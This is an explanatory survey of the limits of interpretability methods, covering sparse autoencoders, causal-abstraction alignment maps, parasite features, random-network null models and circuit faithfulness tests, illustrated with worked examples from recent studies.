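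Suppose each of the six clusters has a prototype at its centre, and x is at (1, 0). The unit for the cluster centred there scores 0. The next nearest prototypes, in the other two inner clusters, are at a squared distance of 3. With λ = 1 their units score −3, and the projection gives the first unit 1 and every other unit 0. With λ = 0.1 they score −0.3, and the three units receive about 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. The number of active units therefore depends on where x lies relative to the prototypes, and the receptive fields can be small closed regions.

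SpaDE's best units scored a perfect F1 on both the inner and the outer concept. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its best units matched all ten image classes more closely than the other encoders' did, and matched four perfectly. SpaDE also sometimes split one cluster into several.

SpaDE replaces one assumption about geometry with another, and these tests favour it because every input belonged to exactly one concept. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but superposition is about features that occur together. Suppose one feature adds (3, 0) to the activation and another adds (0, 3). When both are present, the activation is (3, 3), and a ReLU SAE can reconstruct it by using both units. SpaDE's amounts must sum to 1, so its two units can only produce points on the line between (3, 0) and (0, 3), and it needs a third unit to reconstruct (3, 3).

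The limits on ReLU also apply to single units. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group of ReLU units can isolate some concepts that no single unit can, if we count the concept as present only when the whole group fires. In the six-cluster case, two units are enough. One fires on the inner cluster at (1, 0) and its outer neighbour on one side, and the other fires on the same inner cluster and its neighbour on the other side. They fire together only on the inner cluster, but an analyst who inspected them separately would conclude that each one mixes two concepts.

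Groups of ReLU units are also limited, because the region where all the units in a group fire is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. No group can therefore fire together on a whole ring of points without also firing on a cluster at its centre. The theorem shows that suitable units exist, but not that training will find them.

### Concepts that form curves

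Rings occur in real networks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the days of the week lie around a loop in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, while colours lie on a curved surface. When they moved the activations along such a curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

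An SAE can represent a circle exactly with four units whose directions point right, left, up and down, at most two of which fire at any point. But rotating all four directions by 20 degrees gives an SAE that is just as accurate and, on average, just as sparse. The training objective doesn't favour either set, so the plane is identifiable but the individual directions are not, and an analyst who named the four units would be naming an arbitrary choice of axes.

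Bhalla and colleagues distinguish this compact solution, in which a small fixed group of units covers the whole curve, from one in which each unit covers its own stretch. In the five types of SAE they trained on Llama, the result was in between, with many overlapping units sharing each curve. Reconstruction kept improving until the group was much larger than the curve's dimensions required. On a curve of years, some units responded to the last digit and fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. For the days of the week, the boundaries between units also followed the encoder's bias. TopK units divided the space by angle, and ReLU units divided it with flat cuts.

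Units that belong to the same curve can be identified afterwards by how they fire together or exclude one another. This method recovered known curves for temperature and colour, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because units that belong to several curves make the groups less distinct.

### Recovering features that are known

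Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. So Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 units and set it to use 20 on average, so its size and sparsity were correct. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

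When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, yet explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a variant with nested dictionaries, also recovered almost none. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK lets that number vary between inputs, as it does in these data, but this freedom also lets it reconstruct the data in other ways.

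Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features very unequal frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. This is unsurprising because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can omit the remaining features with almost no loss in reconstruction. The absence of a rare, safety-relevant feature from an SAE is therefore very weak evidence that the network lacks it.

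### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much worse an SAE does on real activations if it cannot fully learn its directions. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One version froze the decoder at random values, and another froze the encoder at random values. A third, the *soft-frozen* version, let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

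The partly frozen SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on the standard tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a unit from example texts, and a second uses the description to predict where the unit fires. The partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. In sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a single unit, they scored 0.69 and 0.72. In causal editing, researchers change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and check that other facts stay the same. The partly frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

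But the soft-frozen version is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was originally perpendicular to. Its encoder also trains without restriction. The versions with a completely frozen part did clearly worse on some tests. With JumpReLU encoders, the fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance and the soft-frozen one 79%, compared with 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. On causal editing, the frozen-decoder version scored at most 0.62 and the frozen-encoder version at most 0.63.

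Sparse probing is the exception, where a completely frozen decoder reached 0.70 and equalled the trained SAE. The test picks whichever of the SAE's 73,728 units best matches the concept, so some unit will do fairly well by chance. This result more seriously undermines the usual practice of searching an SAE for a unit that tracks a concept and treating its existence as a discovery.

### Agreement between random seeds

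If an SAE recovers the network's own features, training it again starting from different random weights should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on SAEs that saw identical data in an identical order. They paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other to maximise total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

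On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 units shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 units shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of each one's units had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched units were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its behaviour well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

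Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a milder interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and a unit from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable units harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to allow for their firing less often. Unstable units from different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space but divided it differently, as the rotated axes of the circle do.

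How often units reappear depends strongly on the encoder:

| Encoder | Average active units | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Higher agreement between seeds in this table doesn't mean that an architecture finds truer features. JumpReLU's units reappear more often than TopK's, yet on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data JumpReLU recovered far fewer of the known features. A strong inductive bias can lead every run to the same wrong answer, just as every single-question tree fitted to the six rows returns "bit 1" even if the target is majority. Agreement between seeds may therefore come from the encoder, although disagreement is still good evidence that the individual units are not identifiable.

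More training data helps only partly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the units matched it under Paulo and Belrose's definition, rising to 29% after 50 million. An analyst who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would be naming units that were still changing. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of units were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

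### SAEs on untrained transformers

An SAE can also produce plausible concepts from a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the SAEs' units predicted where they fired about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random input vector, the scores fell to near chance, so the method needs some consistent structure in the input.

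Text provides sparse structure even when the network is untrained. If a layer's input is a weighted sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the directions but keeps the coefficients. Heap and colleagues show that a small random network can largely preserve this structure, and perhaps strengthen it, despite its nonlinear steps. They leave open whether preservation or strengthening explains the results in transformers.

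Units in the random models tended to fire on one word or a handful of words at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A unit that fires only on "river" is easy to describe, so it can get a high interpretability score without reflecting any learned computation. SAEs may still find more in trained models; Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score fails to show it.

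When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the units that were stable across seeds disappeared, although descriptions of individual units could still score highly. Stability across seeds can therefore be evidence of learning, but it cannot establish that the units are the network's own features.

### How far the failures generalise

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data may be unrealistic. The features occur independently, and they argue that adding the correlations found in real networks would only make recovery harder. But their data are already harder than a real model's in one respect, because the features interfere with each other more. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, so an encoder that measures one feature along its own direction picks up about 1 from that feature and about 0.44 of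 interference from the other 19 active features. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions at this layer, so even 160 active features of equal size would produce interference of only about 0.26. The figures of 7% to 9% are therefore a poor estimate of how much an SAE recovers from a language model, but they do show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss nearly all the features.

A better test bed would have both realistic structure and known answers. SynthSAEBench comes closer to this. It has 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in trees where a specific feature can occur only if a more general one does. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses it to audit the standard tests.

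Chanin's audit also bears on the frozen SAEs. He repeated the standard tests on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. For sparse probing with one unit, the threshold was 0.035, and the trained and frozen SAEs differ by only 0.03. Two other tests in the same collection gave lower scores as an SAE received more training. If a test can barely distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one, a frozen SAE may pass because the test is weak, and the trained SAE's features may still be real. Korznikov and colleagues agree that they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs as such. This defence does not help anyone who has cited the same scores as evidence that an SAE found real features, and it does not apply to the disagreement between seeds, which involves no benchmark.

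The best reply is that recovery would be impossible without bias. TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features because its restriction suited the data and ruled out the solutions that the other encoders reached. Hindupur and colleagues compare this with an earlier result about *disentanglement*, the attempt to recover the separate factors that generated a dataset. In that result, a learner has no guarantee of finding the right factors without assumptions that match the data. Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for SAEs. They prove that training on part of the data eventually yields the same units as training on all of it, but only if the best solution is unique up to the order of its units and training finds it.

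An analyst who accepts this reply has to know something about the geometry of a network's concepts before choosing an encoder, and that geometry is much of what the SAE was supposed to reveal. Some of it can be found without an SAE. Bhalla and colleagues found the loop of weekdays by plotting activations for sentences that differed only in the day. But this required them to suspect in advance that weekdays were worth plotting, just as a probe requires a label.

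## Causal alignment: whether intervention removes the problem

A probe can find a concept in a network's activations and an SAE can give it a direction, but neither result shows that the network uses the concept. Researchers usually test this by intervening. If they change the part of the network that supposedly holds the concept and the output changes as expected, they have more than a correlation. *Causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. Under its definition, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond the same way to matching interventions.

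To match the interventions, an analyst needs an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. This map is the explainer, so the analyst still has to choose a model class for it.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Suppose a network takes two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if the bits are equal in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this *hierarchical equality* task computes B₁, whether bits 1 and 2 are equal, and B₂, whether bits 3 and 4 are equal, and then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. Another algorithm compares bit 1 with bit 3 and bit 2 with bit 4, then checks whether the results are equal. Both algorithms compute the parity of all four bits, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them.

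An *interchange intervention* can distinguish them. The analyst runs the algorithm on a base input but replaces one internal variable with its value on a second input, the source. On the base input 1101, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. On the source input 0110, B₁ is 0. Putting that value into the base run makes B₁ and B₂ equal, so the output becomes 1. The same intervention on the rival's first variable leaves the output at 0, because bits 1 and 3 differ in both inputs.

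The analyst then makes the same swap in the network, copying the activations that supposedly hold B₁ from the source run into the base run. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The result depends on where the analyst looks for the variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes the AND of two bits. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1.8. It is correct on all four inputs.

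Suppose the analyst assumes that h₁ holds bit 1, and swaps it from the source 11 into the base 01. The algorithm would then output 1, since both bits are now 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs 0. The swap fails only because the network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back recovers the two bits as coordinates, and every swap of those coordinates works. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, swapping h₁ gives an IIA of 94%, and swapping the rotated coordinate gives 100%. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output 0 would score 75%.

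*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such rotations by training. It rotates the activations of both runs, copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. On a network trained for hierarchical equality, with objects in place of bits, DAS reached an IIA of 100%.

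Geiger and colleagues also reached 100% IIA on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed in a single word. The algorithm's internal variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the aligned activations could be split into separate representations of the two words, which was not possible for the equality variables. So one could not tell from a perfect IIA whether the network had computed the relation at that point or only stored what it needed to compute it later.

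### A map that contains the algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the task it solves. They make five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with texts and digital images.
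- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that it rarely does.

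The four-bit task shows how the proof works. A layer produces 16 activation vectors, one for each input. The map rewrites each vector in new coordinates, with the first reserved for B₁. The proof uses a map that makes every new coordinate a code number for the entire input, so the first coordinate determines B₁ and every other function of the input.

A swap combines the first coordinate from one input with the remaining coordinates from another. There are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, of which 16 occur in ordinary runs and 240 only after a swap. The algorithm prescribes an output of 1 for half of those 240 and 0 for the other half. Under the third assumption, infinitely many activation vectors lead to each output, so the map can translate each of the 240 combinations back into an unused vector that leads to the prescribed output.

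The resulting map is a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network supplies only activations that lead to each answer. Changing the table's entries aligns the same network with the rival algorithm. The theorem covers only swaps of values that real inputs produce, and only algorithms whose ordinary outputs match the network's. But those are the algorithms that analysts use interventions to choose among.

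### Random networks also pass

A theorem that certain maps exist does not show that training will find them, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by training some. They used rotations and *reversible networks*, which are neural networks whose input can be recovered from their output. Both can be inverted, so the analyst can translate altered coordinates back into activations. Adding layers makes a reversible network more flexible.

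The first experiments tested hierarchical equality, using a three-layer network and inputs made of four vectors. With rotations as the alignment maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. An analyst would conclude that the equality variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With reversible networks as the maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality and did not satisfy the theorem's last assumption.

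The language model experiments used the task of choosing between two names. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping in its value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

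Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but reversible maps reached 100% on randomly weighted models of every size. The smaller models aligned less well after training than before.

A map needed less flexibility as training progressed. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

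### What linearity contributes

These results show that the conclusion depends on assuming linearity. A rotation of a 16-dimensional layer has only 120 adjustable numbers, so it has little room to store an algorithm, and a high score is surprising unless the network already computes most of the algorithm. A reversible network with many layers, used as the map in place of the rotation, can compute the algorithm itself. A DAS score of 100% therefore means that the network implements the algorithm if it stores the algorithm's variables linearly. The swaps do not test that condition, because the analyst built it into the map.

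Sutter and colleagues admit that linear storage seems plausible because rotations track the Pythia model's progress, but they see no formal way to justify the inference. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task themselves. Analysts face the same dilemma as with probes, where a simple class may miss what the network stores and a flexible one may learn what it is meant to detect.

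Some networks store variables nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can encode each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The same symbol at different positions then lies on one line, so a linear map cannot give each position its own subspace. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, although some features in those models need several dimensions. The lack of known cases is a reason to try linear maps first, but most searches have used linear maps and so would have missed many counterexamples.

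### Steering through an unused pathway

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can produce the predicted change in output by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use for the task.

A hypothetical layer has two neurons. The first is +1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second could change the output if it were positive, but it is 0 on every input. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0).

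| What the analyst swaps | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| The diagonal direction between them | (0, 1) | changed |

The third row follows from the formula for swapping along a unit vector v, which adds (v · source − v · base) v to the base activation. For the diagonal, v is (1, 1)/√2 and the two activations differ by √2 along it, so the swap adds (1, 1). The difference between the inputs comes from the first neuron, while the effect on the output comes from the second. An analyst would conclude that the network represents the feature along the diagonal and uses it, although neither neuron does both.

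Makelov and colleagues expect this illusion to be common in the feedforward layers of transformers. These layers have many more hidden neurons than outputs, so activations can vary in many directions without affecting the rest of the network. In the task of choosing between two names, DAS found a direction in such a layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information that passed further mechanistic tests. They consider swaps in the *residual stream*, the main channel between layers, less prone to the illusion.

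In a 2024 reply, recounted in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues objected that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers do not use. This is a good reason not to reject a direction on that ground alone. If the activations above were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the diagonal would describe the feature well, even though only the second neuron affects the output. The second neuron would then vary with the feature in ordinary runs, whereas in the illusory case it varies only when the analyst intervenes.

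### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* finds a broader version of the problem, in which one direction distinguishes the inputs by some feature and another steers the output. Both directions may have real uses, but the connection between them comes from the alignment map, not the network.

The researchers tested this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should be followed by "is", and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the verb the rule predicts. The map took gender from one direction and used it to move the activation along another direction that controls the verb.

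A rotation can only weakly turn a difference along one direction into a change along another, because it has to measure the difference between two inputs and apply the change along the same direction. If the inputs differ only along the first of two perpendicular directions, a swap can move the activation along the second by at most half that difference. A general linear map can measure along one direction, apply the change along another, and amplify it by any amount. The researchers needed very little of this freedom, since their map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates.

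The same kind of map produced a more believable explanation of how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, then adds one to the tens digit if the ones digits sum to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to align the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded in many layers.

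The researchers then removed the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary additions was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% when they removed random pairs of dimensions. If the model relied on this subspace for the carry, removing it should have caused many more errors, since 45 of the 100 pairs of ones digits require a carry. The test is not conclusive because, as the researchers note, language models can compensate for missing parts. But the researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the signal's effect came from the map.

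They also moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional plane and recorded the outputs. For the carry and the gender rule, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs, as one would expect if the network itself connects the feature to the output.

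### Several algorithms in six neurons

Restricting the map further, to groups of individual neurons, still does not guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms with different intermediate steps, and each had an IIA of 100% in several places.

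The opposite approach, finding error-free circuits first and then interpreting their neurons as logic gates, led to the ambiguity already described for small networks. Overdetermination may account for some of this ambiguity, but it cannot explain all the different interpretations of a single circuit, because they share the same neurons and connections.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. This is reasonable if the goal is control, but harder to accept for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, because the incompatible explanations all passed the test that was supposed to decide between them.

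### Which replies restore the evidence

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that loose definitions of computation let a physical system implement almost anything. They still accept that a network implements an algorithm under a complicated map, because the map gives real control over the outputs. But they don't consider every such claim a good explanation, because an explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child uses a general algorithm to judge whether two shapes or two faces are the same, the child should also succeed with arrows.

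They also note that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning the required maps, but this was true of one algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the reversible network being too small. The two algorithms based on equality were easy to align, so the difficulty of learning maps offers little protection.

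Testing a map's predictions on new inputs is a better check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so the map had not captured a general way of choosing between names. However, the test inputs must differ in kind from the training inputs. In the equality task, the maps for random networks scored over 80% even on inputs outside their training data, presumably because the maps, rather than the networks, had learned to compare vectors. Parasite features also pass ordinary tests on new examples. A map that connects gender to verb number can work for nouns absent from its training data, because both directions are present for those nouns too.

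Another reply is to require the map to have more structure. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions is not enough to locate a variable, and ties each concept to its own block of learned coordinates. This makes claims about location clearer, but it does not exclude the lookup table, which also gives each variable its own coordinate. Under this restriction, a successful swap counts as evidence only if the blocks are identified in some other way.

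A wider range of interventions seems more promising. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) defines a *causal abstraction error*, the average distance between an explanation's predictions and the system's behaviour over many inputs and interventions. One version changes the algorithm's variables and finds matching changes to the system. The other changes the system directly and uses the map to work out what the algorithm should do. The second version should be much harder for a lookup table to pass, because the changes may be ones the table was not built to handle, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not cover them.

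Even so, a good score on these tests would not show that the network normally uses the variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. For parasite features, the most useful additional test is to remove the subspace and see whether normal behaviour suffers. The carry variable passed the swap test but did badly on this one, which is a good reason to doubt that explanation of Llama's arithmetic.

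Penalizing the map's complexity would address the lookup table more directly. Under a description-length measure like Voita and Titov's for probes, every entry in the table would add to the description length, so moving the algorithm into the map would not shorten the total description. The penalty would still depend on how the analyst encodes maps, and it would remain small for a parasite feature, which needs only a linear map.

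In the Pythia experiments, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, so its score is almost no evidence about the network. But the number of layers needed for a perfect score fell as training went on. The task, the algorithm and the kinds of map stayed the same, so the fall must reflect something the network learned. It is better evidence about the network than any single accuracy of 100%, but it shows only that the variable became easier to extract and control, not that the network runs the proposed algorithm.

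## Tests that separate the explainer from the model

The Pythia experiments kept the analysis the same and changed only the network. An analyst can go further by repeating the whole analysis on a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism (such as a network with random weights), and comparing the results.

### Null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. The analyst chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the target. The analyst then creates B null networks, repeats the analysis on each, and counts how many do at least as well:

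p = (1 + number of null networks with T at least as high as the target's) / (B + 1)

If the target were another draw from the null networks, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, for any number of null networks B. Twenty null networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

The paper applied this test to linear probes on BERT, using 100 copies of the model with random weights. On film reviews, probes at every layer predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. A random network's activations still depend on which words a review contains, and words like "dreadful" are good clues. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

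A layer may contain the information even if its probe fails to beat the null. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the vectors for individual words, and it survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment probes also had only 900 training sentences to fit 768 weights, so noise could have hidden a real difference.

Beating the null is also limited evidence, because training changes many things besides the mechanism in question. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, therefore compares the results for each equation with those from five untrained networks and at least 15 networks trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these null results. This helps to exclude concepts that training on any such equation would produce.

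Other nulls change less of the network:

| Null | What it preserves | What beating it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture | Training matters | Training may have changed something else |
| Some blocks random | Word vectors and the other blocks | The trained blocks contribute | Later blocks receive unfamiliar activations |
| Random rotation of a layer | Distances and angles | Individual neurons matter | Many explainers are unaffected by rotation |
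| Early checkpoint | Architecture and starting weights | Later training matters | The mechanism may already have formed |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Labels and activations are related | Almost any regular property passes |

Randomising only the blocks helped locate geographical knowledge in Pythia-160M. A linear probe on the model's initial word vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Random blocks reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks slightly improved it. An analyst who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the trained blocks with knowledge that was mostly in the word vectors.

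Random rotations are useless for testing a linear probe. If a probe with weights w gives the activation x the score w·x, then after a rotation R, a probe with weights Rw gives the same score, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. Rotation preserves the length of the weights, so a ridge penalty is also unchanged, and the probe does equally well before and after. Shuffled labels are too easy to beat. In *PhysSAE*, every concept passed a test that shuffled its values across points in space and time, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that all the concepts share with the network's activations.

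Nulls also work when the explainer is a language model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude reads a network's weights and tries to name the network's task. The prompt always allows the answer "untrained", so if Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, that task must come from Claude's prior expectations. A second control reorders the hidden units without changing the function, so a faithful reading should stay the same. This control was nearly trivial for Claude to pass, so passing it is little evidence of a faithful reading.

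Three other tests use the same logic. Control tasks randomise a probe's labels, frozen SAEs randomise part of the explainer, and the third test aligns algorithms with random networks.

### Testing circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three strict criteria:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the full model on about half the inputs, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
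- **Independence.** Once the researcher disables the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit, which is presumably useless.

Two of the circuits came from transformers compiled from short programs, and these passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. Two circuits from GPT-2 small, one for choosing between two names and one for completing a range of years, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the year circuit without making it less faithful.

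These circuits were still far from arbitrary. The name and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and disabling any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

The strict tests can be too lenient with small samples. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit beats the model, but not by how much, so a circuit could pass by doing far better than the model on half the inputs and far worse on the rest.

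The results also depend on how researchers disable a component. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, disabling the name or year circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. The forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports a related problem with the name circuit, where researchers replace activations with an average over other prompts. Faithfulness rose with the number of prompts in the average, and averaging over only about four was enough to reproduce the published score of 87%.

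### Agreement across classes

Analysts can also fit several explainers and trust what they have in common. Thackshanaramana proposes a *reliability score* for each case on which a group of models makes the same prediction:

R(x) = average, over all pairs of models, of the rank correlation between their SHAP values for x

He calculated the score from four of his five models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. He recommends reporting an explanation when the score is above 0.7 and disclosing uncertainty when it is below 0.5. But he chose these thresholds using the same datasets, and he describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

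The choice of models also inflates the score. Four of the five are tree ensembles, so six of the ten pairs compare two tree ensembles. Suppose the tree ensembles correlate at 0.95 with one another but at 0.35 with logistic regression. The score is then (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.35)/10, or 0.71, which counts as reliable although the only linear model disagrees with every tree ensemble. If each model takes a turn as the fifth, four of the five checks test only whether another tree ensemble agrees. Averaging only over pairs from different classes would give 0.35 and reveal the disagreement.

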